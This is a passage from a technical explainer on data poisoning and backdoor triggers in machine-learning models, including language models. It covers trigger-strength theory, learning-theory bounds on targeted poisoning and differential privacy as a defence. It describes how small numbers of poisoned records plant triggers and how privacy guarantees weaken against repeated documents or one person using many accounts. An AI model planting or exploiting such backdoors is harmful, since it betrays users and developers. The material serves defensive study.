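The triggers discussed so far are either present or absent, but a trigger in an image also has a strength, such as the brightness of a planted patch. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, ask how strong a trigger must be when the poisoned share is small. They present the answer as an explanation of why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as ordinary data is added.

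Their data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each label. The attacker takes a fraction of one cloud, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other label. Since that cloud is half the data, the data share s is half the fraction. At test time, the attacker moves an input by the same distance α. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron, which gives each input the score

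> f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of the score determines the label. The weights w make it a linear classifier, u is the direction the neuron responds to, and β sets how strongly it responds to large values in that direction. Seddik and Seddik compare two versions.

Without feature learning, β is 0. The poisoned points tilt w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to s·α. A triggered input is also displaced by α, so its score changes in proportion to s·α². As s falls, α has to grow in proportion to s^(−1/2) to keep the success rate the same.

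With feature learning, u points along the trigger. The poison moves β from zero to a value proportional to s·α², and the neuron multiplies β by the square of the displacement. The score therefore changes in proportion to s·α⁴, so α only has to grow as s^(−1/4) to keep that change constant as s shrinks.

Putting numbers into their formulas shows the difference. Suppose the clean classifier is 93% accurate, the attacker wants 90% success, and the unit of distance is the spread of each cloud:

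| Fraction of one cloud poisoned | Strength needed without feature learning | Strength needed with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.05%, a 20-fold smaller share | 112 | 12.6 |
| Increase | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |

Feature learning makes it much easier for an attacker with a small share to approach the highest success rate possible with that share, about 98.5% in this example, but it doesn't raise that limit.

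In both versions, clean accuracy is unchanged to first order in s, so halving a small share cuts the loss of accuracy to about a quarter. This is because, to first order, the poison moves the scores of both clouds by the same amount in the same direction, so one label gains the accuracy that the other loses. Answers near the boundary still change, so the average shift is first order in s even though accuracy hardly changes.

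### Does this explain the constant count?

Seddik and Seddik's result explains something weaker than the finding by Souly and colleagues, though they call it the theoretical counterpart of that finding. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the corpus grows 20-fold, their share of the corpus falls 20-fold, and under the formula the trigger must then be 2.1 times as strong. If the trigger stays the same, the share must also stay the same, so the number of poisoned documents has to grow 20-fold. In the pretraining experiments, the trigger was the same short phrase at every size, and the number of poisoned documents did not grow.

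The formula contains only shares because the neuron minimises its average loss over unlimited data. This corresponds to training the one-weight model to its minimum loss, where the share also determines the result. Seddik and Seddik leave training on a finite sample to future work.

Seddik and Seddik's model has no penalty on weights, but the clean data have a similar effect. Clean points vary in the direction of the trigger, so a large weight in that direction adds noise to their scores, and training on them pulls the weight back towards zero. The required trigger strength is proportional to this spread. (In their discussion they say the opposite, that triggers along high-variance directions need less strength, but their formula implies that they need more.) As the spread shrinks to zero, so does the required strength, whatever the share of poisoned data. A phrase that almost never occurs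 in clean text is closer to this limit than to the cases they tested, so their model may be able to agree with the language-model experiments there.

Their experiments closely match the predicted exponents, with fitted slopes of about −1/2 and −1/4 on synthetic data and three sets of images. For the image fits, they trained on points drawn from bell curves matched to the images, not on the images themselves. They poisoned 1% to 36% of one class, or 0.5% to 18% of the data. Even 0.5% is about 3,000 times the share that was enough in the 13-billion-parameter model, so applying the exponents to pretraining is a long extrapolation. A separate comparison shows that a neural network needs a weaker trigger when it learns features than when its features stay nearly fixed. This supports the ordering of the two cases but not the constant count.

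### When a stronger trigger backfires

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, but an attacker may be free to choose only the training strength. For example, an attacker who plans to put a sticker on a road sign can make the sticker in the training images as vivid as they like, while the real one has to stay small. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study this case for linear classifiers with a penalty on weights, trained to the minimum of their loss, when the number of features is comparable to the number of training examples.

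They find that the attack's success rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks, and then declines. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify with only a small weight on the trigger's direction, and the penalty favours small weights. At test time the weaker trigger meets that small weight and has little effect. For a squared loss, the influence of the training trigger has the form

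> weight on the trigger's direction ≈ A·α / (B + C·α²)

which is largest at α = √(B/C). For small shares, A and C are proportional to s and B doesn't depend on it. The best training strength therefore grows as s^(−1/2), and the weight it produces shrinks as s^(1/2). With a 20-fold smaller share, the attacker's best training trigger is 4.5 times as strong, yet the weight it leaves in the classifier is 4.5 times smaller. As in the one-weight model, a penalty combined with training to the minimum makes the share matter.

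Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. When the trigger is weak, poisoned examples look like ordinary ones with the wrong label, and the classifier loses some accuracy by fitting them. A strong trigger separates poisoned examples from ordinary ones, so the classifier moves back towards the one it would have learned from clean data. This gain appears only when the training set is limited. With unlimited data, the calculated accuracy is the same for all strong triggers.

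Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on photographs from two classes of a standard image set, with 5% of the data poisoned. Logistic regression followed the predicted curves closely, and a deeper network, ResNet-18, showed the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success. They also found that the most effective triggers lie in directions where the clean data vary least. This agrees with Seddik and Seddik's formula rather than with their description of it.

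## How much worse can error on a chosen input be than average error?

In ordinary training, a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to install a trigger, and adding clean data barely changes the number needed. A different training method might resist poisoning better. To find out how much better, learning theorists study the best possible learner against an attacker who targets a single input. In the setting Hanneke and colleagues study, the attacker sees the test input, its correct answer and the whole training set, then replaces a fraction s of the records with anything. The learner knows s but not which input the attacker has picked.

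The learner's targeted error is the fraction of test inputs on which this attacker can force a wrong answer, using a separate attack for each input. It differs from the targeted shift by at most the learner's error without an attack.

### When some rule is always right

In the realisable case, the learner chooses from a class of rules, one of which gives the right answer to every input. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, d = 3 for straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side. These lines can split any three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways.

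An attacker who has to tamper with the data before the test input is drawn can only raise the average error. The learner picks the rule that best fits the tampered data. The attacker replaces at most a fraction s of the records, and the true rule is wrong only on those, so the best-fitting rule is wrong on at most s of the tampered data. It may also be wrong on the original records that the attacker replaced, which adds at most another s, so it is wrong on at most 2s of the original data. With enough data, its average error on new inputs is therefore also at most about 2s, whatever d is.

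An attacker who knows the test input can do much more damage. Suppose the data covers ten unrelated yes-or-no questions (d = 10) and s is 1%. Nine of the questions are rare, each making up 1.9% of the data and of ordinary use. The learner gives each question its majority answer, so to change the answer to a rare question, the attacker has to change just over half of its records, or about 0.95% of the data. That leaves too little to change a second answer. If the attacker has to choose a question in advance, the average error is 1.9%. If they know which question will be asked, they can change the answer to any of the nine, and the targeted error is 9 × 1.9% = 17.1%.

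No other learner can avoid this entirely. If the attacker changes half of a rare question's records, the data contain equal numbers of yes and no answers whichever answer is correct, so the learner can only guess. Guessing on the nine rare questions gives a targeted error of about 8.6%, still more than four times the limit on average error.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable targeted error is of order s × d in general. Their lower bound comes from a similar construction, with d − 1 rare inputs, each with frequency s/2. The attacker can usually relabel every record of any one of these inputs, so the learner has no reliable evidence about that input's correct label.

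The upper limit comes from splitting the N training records into about 7sN groups of about 1/(7s) records each, training one rule on each group and taking a majority vote. An attacker who changes sN records can reach at most about a seventh of the groups, or a sixth after rounding. A good learner trained on one clean group is wrong on at most a fraction 7sd of inputs on average. Therefore, a sixth or more of the clean rules can be wrong on at most a fraction 42sd of inputs. On every other input, less than a third of the votes are wrong even after the attack, so the majority is right.

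The targeted error is therefore at most 42sd, and some tasks force it to be at least sd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the large gap between these multipliers. At s = 1% and d = 10, the upper limit is 420%, which gives no information. With d = 10, the upper limit is useful only when s is below about 0.24%.

The running example has 100,000 unrelated questions. If each had a yes-or-no answer, d would be 100,000, and sd would be 100 for a contributor with 0.1% of the data. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theory sets no useful limit here, which is consistent with the targeted shift of about 99%. A contributor's advantage from aiming at one input depends on how many separate things the learner has to memorise.

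### Budgets that vanish and budgets that don't

Gao and colleagues consider an attacker whose budget of b records becomes a vanishing fraction of the data as N grows. They prove that the targeted error still falls towards zero for any class of rules that is learnable without an attack.

The simplest proof uses a learner that draws √(N/b) records at random and ignores the rest. The chance that this sample contains any tampered record is at most √(b/N). For an attacker with 250 records, the number that planted a gibberish trigger at every model size tested, this gives:

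| Records in the dataset, N | Records the learner uses | Chance of drawing a tampered one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63 | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 632 | 0.16% |
| 10 billion | 6,325 | 0.016% |

As the dataset grows, the learner trains on more records but is less likely to draw a poisoned one. Training a language model on only 6,325 of ten billion documents would be impractical, but the method shows that a fixed number of poisoned records does not have to stay as effective as the dataset grows. The method assumes that the attacker can't predict which records will be drawn. Gao and colleagues defend against an attacker who can by taking a vote among separately trained rules.

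If the attacker instead controls a constant fraction of the data, however small, the targeted error can approach 100%. In Gao and colleagues' example, the inputs lie on two parallel circles, one above the other. The right answer is yes on the upper circle and no on the lower one, so a plane between them separates the answers. The attacker flips the answers on a short arc around the target and on the matching arc at the opposite side of the other circle. The tampered data then fit a tilted plane exactly. Any learner that would eventually find the tilted plane if it were the true one must therefore get the target wrong. The attacker can do this to any input on either circle.

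Gao and colleagues' result is compatible with the limit of 42sd, which caps the voting learner's targeted error at 1.3% for planes of this kind (d = 3) when s = 0.01%. Their result applies only to learners whose error on clean data falls to zero, on every possible task, as the data grow. The voting learner trains each rule on about 1/(7s) records however much data there is, so it cannot learn some fine distinctions. A learner that eventually fits any pattern supported by a fraction s of the data will also fit a pattern invented by someone who controls that fraction.

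Gao and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on several kinds of model trained on real data. The more accurate models, convolutional networks in particular, tended to be more vulnerable. They think complex models are easier to mislead at one chosen point because they fit the training data more closely. Neither a penalty on weights nor dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training, helped against the attacks.

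### When no rule is always right

Many questions have no answer that is always right, since customers can disagree about the same kettle. Theorists call this the agnostic case. Hanneke and colleagues study it using a learner that sees N tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and has to predict one more toss. The attacker knows how that last toss will land and can change some of the N tosses before the learner sees them.

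Suppose the coin is fair, N is 1,000,000 and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time. The number of heads falls within 1,000 of 500,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who can change 1,000 tosses, 0.1% of the data, can nearly always reverse the majority. Doing so whenever the majority would have been right raises the learner's error to about 98%.

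The same thing happens to every deterministic learner, one that always makes the same prediction from the same data. As the coin's bias goes from 0 to 1, the learner's chance of predicting heads goes continuously from 0 to 1 (otherwise the learner fails on a coin that always lands the same way). At some bias, the chance is therefore exactly one half. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that for nearly every dataset from such a coin, about √N changes are enough to make the learner predict either heads or tails. The attacker can therefore get whichever prediction they want with about 1/√N of the data, up to a logarithmic factor.

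The majority learner's error near 100% is less bad than it sounds, because it occurs with a fair coin, where any learner would be wrong at least half the time. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the attacker has to change 40% of the tosses to flip the majority. Hanneke and colleagues construct a deterministic learner whose targeted error is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's error, plus a term of order sd. They show that the constant must be at least 2.

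### Why randomness helps

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can do much better by making random choices. For the coin, it draws about 1/s tosses at random and predicts the majority outcome. With s = 0.1%, that is about 1,000 tosses. By changing 1,000 of the million tosses, the attacker lowers the proportion of heads from 50% to 49.9%. A random sample of 1,001 tosses still has a majority of heads 47.5% of the time, so the learner's error on a fair coin rises to about 52.5% instead of 98%.

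A deterministic learner has to switch its prediction from tails to heads at some point as the data changes, and near that point the attacker can flip the prediction with a small change to the data. The randomised learner's chance of predicting heads changes gradually with the data, so a small change has only a small effect.

A smaller sample also makes the learner less accurate when there is no attack, because a sample from a slightly biased coin will sometimes favor the wrong side. If the learner draws k tosses, the attack adds about 0.8·s·√k to its error on a fair coin, and sampling adds at most about 0.17/√k to its error on a biased one. The best k is therefore proportional to 1/s, which makes both increases proportional to √s.

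An attacker who knew which tosses the learner was going to draw could change enough of them to reverse the majority every time. Chornomaz and colleagues show how the learner can avoid this. It works out the probability P that its random draw of tosses would lead it to predict heads, then draws a single random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is below P. Even an attacker who knows r succeeds only by moving P from one side of r to the other. In this example they can move P by only 2.5 percentage points, so they succeed for only 2.5% of the values of r.

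For a finite class of rules, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to e^(−t × the rule's error on the training data). This method comes from differential privacy. Replacing a fraction s of the data changes each rule's error by at most s, and so its probability by a factor of at most e^(2ts). Raising t favours accurate rules more strongly but makes the choice easier to influence. For a class of m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues set t to √(ln m / s). If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite list using a small random sample, which the attacker has probably not touched.

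Excess error is the targeted error minus the error of the best rule in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable excess error is of order √(sd), up to a logarithmic factor. At s = 1% and d = 10, √(sd) is 32%, compared with 10% for sd in the realisable case. As before, these figures give only the scale. The proven lower limit is √(sd)/36, or 0.9% for these values, and the proven upper limit is below 100% only when sd is less than about four in a million.

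No learner can do better than order √s on a single coin. The learner's chance of predicting heads has to be near 0 when the bias is 1/2 − √s and near 1 when it is 1/2 + √s, since otherwise the excess error is already of order √s without an attack. The interval between these biases contains about 1/√s pieces of length 2s, so the chance has to change by at least about √s across one of them. The attacker picks a coin whose bias is in the middle of that piece and changes a fraction s of the tosses, which moves the apparent bias to whichever end is worse for the learner.

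With d equally common coins, each supplies 1/d of the data, so an attacker who controls a share s of the data can change a share sd of the target coin's tosses. That is why the formula includes d. The proof draws the coins' biases independently at random so that the learner can't learn about one coin from the others.

Collecting more data does not remove the problem, because for every learner there is a fixed task on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(sd) at infinitely many dataset sizes.

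### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The rates above describe the hardest task for a whole class of rules, while Wang and colleagues study how much poison a learner can tolerate at one particular input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets that input right with a fixed probability, such as 75%. Their Lethal Dose Conjecture states that, in a training set of N examples, no learner can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones at that input. Under the conjecture, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, and can insert and remove about that many examples, could reduce any learner's chance of answering correctly to that of a random guess. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, because poisoning cannot change their predictions.

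Intuitively, a learner needs n examples to understand the task. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one of them on average.

Wang and colleagues present proofs for three kinds of task:

- In instance memorization, the task that the running example resembles, n is about the number of inputs. With 100,000 questions and a million records, N/n is about ten, which is the number of ordinary records about each question.
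- In bijection uncovering, the learner can already sort inputs into the right groups and only has to learn which label belongs to which group. With ten groups, n is about ten, and a learner with a million records can tolerate on the order of 100,000 poisoned ones.
- In the third task, each of k classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points around an unknown centre. An input near the border between two classes needs more clean examples than one near the middle of its class, and takes less poison to flip.

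They also give a general argument. Suppose the data could come from either of two sources, and the right answer at the chosen input depends on which. Let δ be the total variation distance between single records from the two sources. A learner needs at least about 1/δ records to tell the sources apart. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing δN records on average. If 1/δ records are also enough to tell them apart, then n is about 1/δ and the attacker needs about N/n changes.

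But 1/δ records are often too few when the answers are noisy. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the learner needs about 1,100 tosses for heads to be in the majority with 75% probability. For a million tosses, N/n is then about 900, but an attacker has to change about 10,000 tosses to reverse the majority. The gap grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so the limit of N/n cannot hold with one constant for every noisy task. The result for bell-shaped clouds has the same weakness, because its stated bound gives only a minimum for n. The conjecture seems sound when answers are consistent, but when they are noisy it seems to underestimate how many changed records the best learners can withstand.

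The best learner's tolerance grows with the corpus whether or not the conjecture is true, since the conjecture concerns only the upper limit on tolerance. If a learner gets an input right by a clear margin when trained on n examples, a vote among copies trained on separate parts of a corpus of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. If n stays the same and the corpus grows twentyfold, the vote can tolerate about twenty times as many.

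In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed while the corpus grew by about that factor. A few hundred examples can control a model because of how developers usually train models, but not every learner has to be so easy to influence.

The gain in tolerance depends on n staying the same as N grows. If only ten documents discuss a village's history, adding a billion documents about other subjects makes the village harder to find in a random sample, so n grows as fast as N and N/n stays at about ten. A trigger is different because adding a meaningless phrase to an input usually doesn't change the right response. A learner can work out that response from ordinary data if it ignores unfamiliar phrases until a sizeable part of the corpus shows that they matter.

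## What does differential privacy guarantee at every input?

The voting and randomised learners are particular methods that limit what a contributor can do at a chosen input. Differential privacy is instead a condition that many training procedures can meet, including those for neural networks. Researchers developed it to protect the people described in a dataset, because if one record barely changes the result, the result reveals little about that record. The same limit applies to a record written to change the model, and *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) studies it as a defence.

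### The definition

A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

> P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one record can multiply the probability of an outcome. At ε = 0.1 the factor is at most 1.105, so an outcome that has a 20% chance without a record has at most a 22.1% chance with it, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies with the two datasets swapped, so including the record can't lower the chance much either. Developers usually set δ well below one over the number of people in the data, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

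S can be any set of models, such as all those that recommend a certain kettle, or all those that write gibberish after a certain phrase. The definition covers every set, so nobody has to list the phrases in advance. It also covers anything that someone later computes from the trained model without going back to the training data, a property called post-processing. This includes the model's answer to any input, even one picked after studying the finished model, and further fine-tuning on other people's data. A backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew much stronger during clean fine-tuning. If the pretraining had been differentially private, the same bound would have applied before and after the fine-tuning.

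The probabilities are over the randomness of training, so one record can still change a particular model. At ε = 0.1, it may change which model comes out in up to 5% of training runs, and a developer who trains once can't tell whether theirs was one of them. The guarantee also requires that the contributor can't predict the random numbers. Ma and colleagues allow an attacker to know all the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise itself.

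### From the privacy parameter to the shift

Let p be the probability of some event with the record in the data and q the probability without it. With δ = 0, the definition gives p ≤ e^ε·q. For the opposite event, with the datasets swapped, it gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε·(1 − p). The gap p − q is largest when both hold with equality, which happens at q = 1/(1 + e^ε) and p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Therefore, at every input x,

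> shift(x) ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 and is close to ε/2 when ε is small.

For k records, we can change the dataset one record at a time. Each change multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε), a result known as group privacy. The bound on the shift becomes tanh(kε/2):

| Privacy parameter ε per record | Records from the contributor | Largest possible shift at any input |
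|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 250 | 100%, so no bound |
| 0.0008 | 250 | 10% |

This bound depends on the number of examples the contributor supplied, not on the size of the whole dataset or the contributor's share of it. Installing a trigger similarly depends on the number of poisoned examples.

The bound on the shift overstates how much a few records can change the probability of a rare behaviour. The 46% shift in the second row is possible only for an event that goes from a 27% chance to a 73% chance. If a model would otherwise send out a user's credentials once in a million requests, ten records at ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million. Limiting 250 records to a 10% chance of planting this behaviour takes an ε of about 0.046, which is 57 times the 0.0008 that the bound on the shift would require. The looser ε would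 not limit the marketing campaign as tightly, because a shopping assistant already recommends the kettle some of the time.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network under this condition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, so that each record has the same small chance of being in it.
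2. Compute the gradient for each record separately. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise from a bell curve to every entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a step, as usual.
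5. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Clipping keeps any record from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise hides movements of that size. Random batches also reduce a record's influence, because a record that is probably absent from a training step has less effect on that step's outcome. The last part of the argument relies on composition, the rule that privacy loss accumulates over repeated uses of the same data. A developer who trains ten private models on one dataset and keeps the best has to count the privacy loss from all ten.

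VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in 2025, shows the scale this requires. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps with about 518,000 sequences of text in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. With a billion entries, the noise vector is about 19,400 times as long as C. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 0.04C, which is small next to an average gradient that can be as long as C. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19C, far longer than any average gradient. The developers cut the training sequences to 1,024 tokens partly so that they could use such large batches.

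These figures also allow a rough estimate of how a trigger would fare. Suppose, as in the one-weight model, that one weight responds only to the trigger, and that every poisoned gradient has the full length C and points along that weight. The training data held 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence entered about four batches. Over the whole run, k poisoned sequences push the weight by about 4.1k units, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.614 × √100,000, or about 194 of the same units. The shift in the weight's distribution is then the distance between two bell curves:

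| Poisoned sequences | Bound implied by VaultGemma's ε of 2 | Rough estimate for one weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.8% |
| 10 | None | 8% |
| 50 | None | 40% |
| 250 | None | 99% |

The estimate assumes steps of constant size and ignores everything else the poisoned text might change, so it is not a guarantee. It suggests that a single pair of ε and δ greatly overstates what one sequence can do. It also suggests that the missing bound for 250 sequences reflects a real weakness, since their combined push would be five times the noise. Reducing that shift to 10% with the same batches and steps would require a σ of about 13. The averaged noise would then be 0.78C, nearly as long as the longest possible average gradient.

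### Records and contributors

Every ε applies to a protected unit, which is often smaller than one contributor's data. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length would span at least two sequences. VaultGemma's developers also sampled documents from some sources up to seven times. Each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee, so one such document could occupy 14 sequences.

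VaultGemma's stated guarantee is empty for a document that spans 14 sequences. For k sequences, δ grows to δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). VaultGemma has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 in ten billion, so this expression passes 100% at 13 sequences. From that point, the guarantee doesn't rule out even a behaviour that would never appear without the document.

To limit a contributor's influence, a developer has to treat everything that contributor supplies as the protected unit. The developer can add up each contributor's gradients within a step and clip the total to a maximum length C, so that the same limit applies to someone with 1,000 records as to someone with one. The drawback is that this limit also applies to a newspaper with a million accurate articles, because it counts as one contributor.

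Alternatively, the developer can limit each contributor to k records and divide the privacy budget by k. This works only if the limit is a fixed number of records rather than a share of the dataset. A cap of 0.1% of the 260-billion-token dataset would allow one contributor about 155,000 poisoned documents, and limiting their combined effect to a 10% shift would require an ε of about 0.0000013 per document. With a cap of ten documents per contributor, an ε of 0.02 per document would be enough.

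Both methods depend on knowing who the contributors are. A person who opens ten accounts counts as ten contributors, and a guarantee of 5% for each account becomes 46% for the person, or 91% with thirty accounts. DP-SGD can't detect this, because its only information about contributors is the labels that the developer attaches to the records. A platform can check the identities of paid annotators, but a developer who collects web pages often doesn't know who wrote them, and one person can write under many names.

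### How private models do against attacks

Ma and colleagues proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve. Their attacker gives each possible model a cost, such as its squared distance from the model they want, and changes k records to reduce the average cost over the randomness of training. If δ = 0 and costs are never negative,

> average cost after the attack ≥ e^(−kε) × average cost before it

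The attacker therefore needs at least 24 records to reduce the cost tenfold at ε = 0.1, but may need only two at ε = 2. With δ above zero, the attacker might reduce the cost to zero.

They then attacked two kinds of private linear model, one that adds noise to the finished weights and one that adds a random term to the loss. On the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, the attacker changed up to 100 records to make the model classify a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal, and succeeded against both kinds. On 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, changing 100 records considerably raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines. The attacks got stronger as k and ε grew, as the theory predicts, but they still fell short of the limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that the limit may be loose because it does not depend on how the learner works, or that better attacks may exist.

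Early evidence suggested that differential privacy could protect neural networks from altered training data only with a large loss of accuracy. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made small changes to training photographs but kept the labels correct. The changes aligned the photographs' gradients with the gradient that would make the network mislabel one chosen photograph. With 1% of the training set altered, the attack worked on a standard network in 90% of trials. DP-SGD could reduce the success rate to below 15%, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by over 20%.

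Privacy reduced accuracy much less when Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, started from a network already trained on a larger public image collection and trained only its final layers on CIFAR-10. The backdoor's trigger was a small patch. Without privacy, the network was 91.2% accurate, and the backdoor worked on 98.1% of triggered images when they poisoned half of one class. When they poisoned a tenth of the class, about 1% of the data, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the success rate to at most 1%, with 88.7% accuracy. The privacy guarantee did not cover the public images, so it would not have limited the effect of a backdoor planted among them.

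A tenth of one class is about 500 images, and at ε = 2 the group-privacy bound for 500 records is 100%. The defence therefore worked much better than the theory guarantees, at least against an attacker who did not try to get around it. At ε = 1, however, attack success rose again as Razmi and colleagues poisoned more of the class.

Researchers disagree about why DP-SGD helps against backdoors. Razmi and colleagues cite earlier work by Hong and colleagues, where it did poorly against them, and a paper by Jagielski and Oprea arguing that the resistance may come from settings other than the noise. In Razmi and colleagues' own tests, the noise reduced both the attack's success and the model's accuracy, but the size of each effect depended on the clipping length, the optimiser and the learning rate. One combination of heavy noise, tight clipping and a small learning rate left the backdoor in place,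 possibly because the network could still learn a striking, repeated patch when it could hardly learn ordinary images. The best defence they tried was a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, without privacy noise.

They also tried label privacy, which hides only the label of each record. One such method, ALIBI, reached 89.5% accuracy with the same near-zero attack success and took less than half the training time of DP-SGD. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the record.

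### When a group coordinates

*Crowding Out The Noise* tests the signal-planting groups of Hardt and colleagues on models trained with DP-SGD, using résumés, two image datasets and bank-marketing records. On all four datasets, the smallest share of the data that a group needed for nearly complete success rose as ε fell from 15 to 1.

They also prove a theorem about a group that can steer its members' gradients towards a model it wants. The group's pull grows with its share and with the clipping length, while the noise keeps the model some distance from the target. Raising the clipping length strengthens the pull but also adds noise, so it can help or hinder the group overall. The theorem gives a minimum for the group's success, so a developer can't use it to show that a group will fail. The only upper limit on success comes from group privacy, and that limit is weak when a group has hundreds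 of members.

Stronger privacy also had a very uneven effect on accuracy. These are the results with the clipping length set to the median gradient length:

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86% | 61% | 49% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

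On the photographs, tighter clipping recovered part of the loss, reaching 57% accuracy at ε = 1. The researchers conclude that a company can't rely on privacy to shut out a determined group without making its own model uncompetitive. They also warn that a platform could cite privacy as a pretext for weakening its organised users, although they found no specific case of this.

### What privacy costs a language model

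VaultGemma was the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start when Google released it in September 2025, and a study published a year later still used it as its example of private pretraining. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
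|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* describes private training as about five years behind ordinary training. The paper's memorisation test gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The test detected no memorised text in the private model, while every non-private Gemma model tested sometimes reproduced the continuation. This agrees with the estimate that one sequence has little effect, but it doesn't test the effect of a trigger that many sequences share.

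General knowledge declined most, as we would expect, since differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any few records. The later study, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), found that a fact has to recur several times before a privately trained model learns it. At stricter privacy settings, the model didn't learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

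They also fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. On AI topics too recent for its pretraining data, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 33.8% and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The differences are small, and the gap at ε = 16 was not statistically significant, though human raters also found more unsupported claims in that model's articles than in the non-private model's.

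The private models wrote false statements about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues link this to flatter output distributions, which give more probability to wrong words. A developer who uses privacy to keep out a dishonest contributor's claims may therefore get a model that generates more false claims. Limiting 250 records to a 10% shift requires an ε of 0.0008, about 2,500 times stricter than VaultGemma's. We should expect these harms to be far greater at that setting.

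### How little a contributor gains by lying

A bound at every input also changes the incentive to misreport. McSherry and Talwar showed this in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) for auctions and pricing, where people may lie about what they would pay. The paper also introduced the method that Chornomaz and colleagues later used to pick a rule at random.

Suppose again that a contributor's satisfaction with the trained model is a number between 0 and 1. If the protected unit is everything the contributor supplies, their average satisfaction can't change by more than the shift in the distribution of trained models. Swapping honest records for dishonest ones therefore raises it by at most tanh(ε/2) if D and D′ may differ by a replacement. If D and D′ may differ only by an addition or a removal, a swap counts as two changes and the limit is tanh(ε). At ε = 0.1, these limits are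 about 5% and 10%.

The limit from differential privacy does not depend on K, the measure of how narrow the contributor's concerns are, whereas the limit from a share cap is K·s. The kettle maker who could gain 99% under a 0.1% cap can gain at most 10% under this limit, even though they care about only one question. If lying is as bad for them as losing 1% of their satisfaction, an ε of 0.01 is enough to remove the incentive to lie under either definition.

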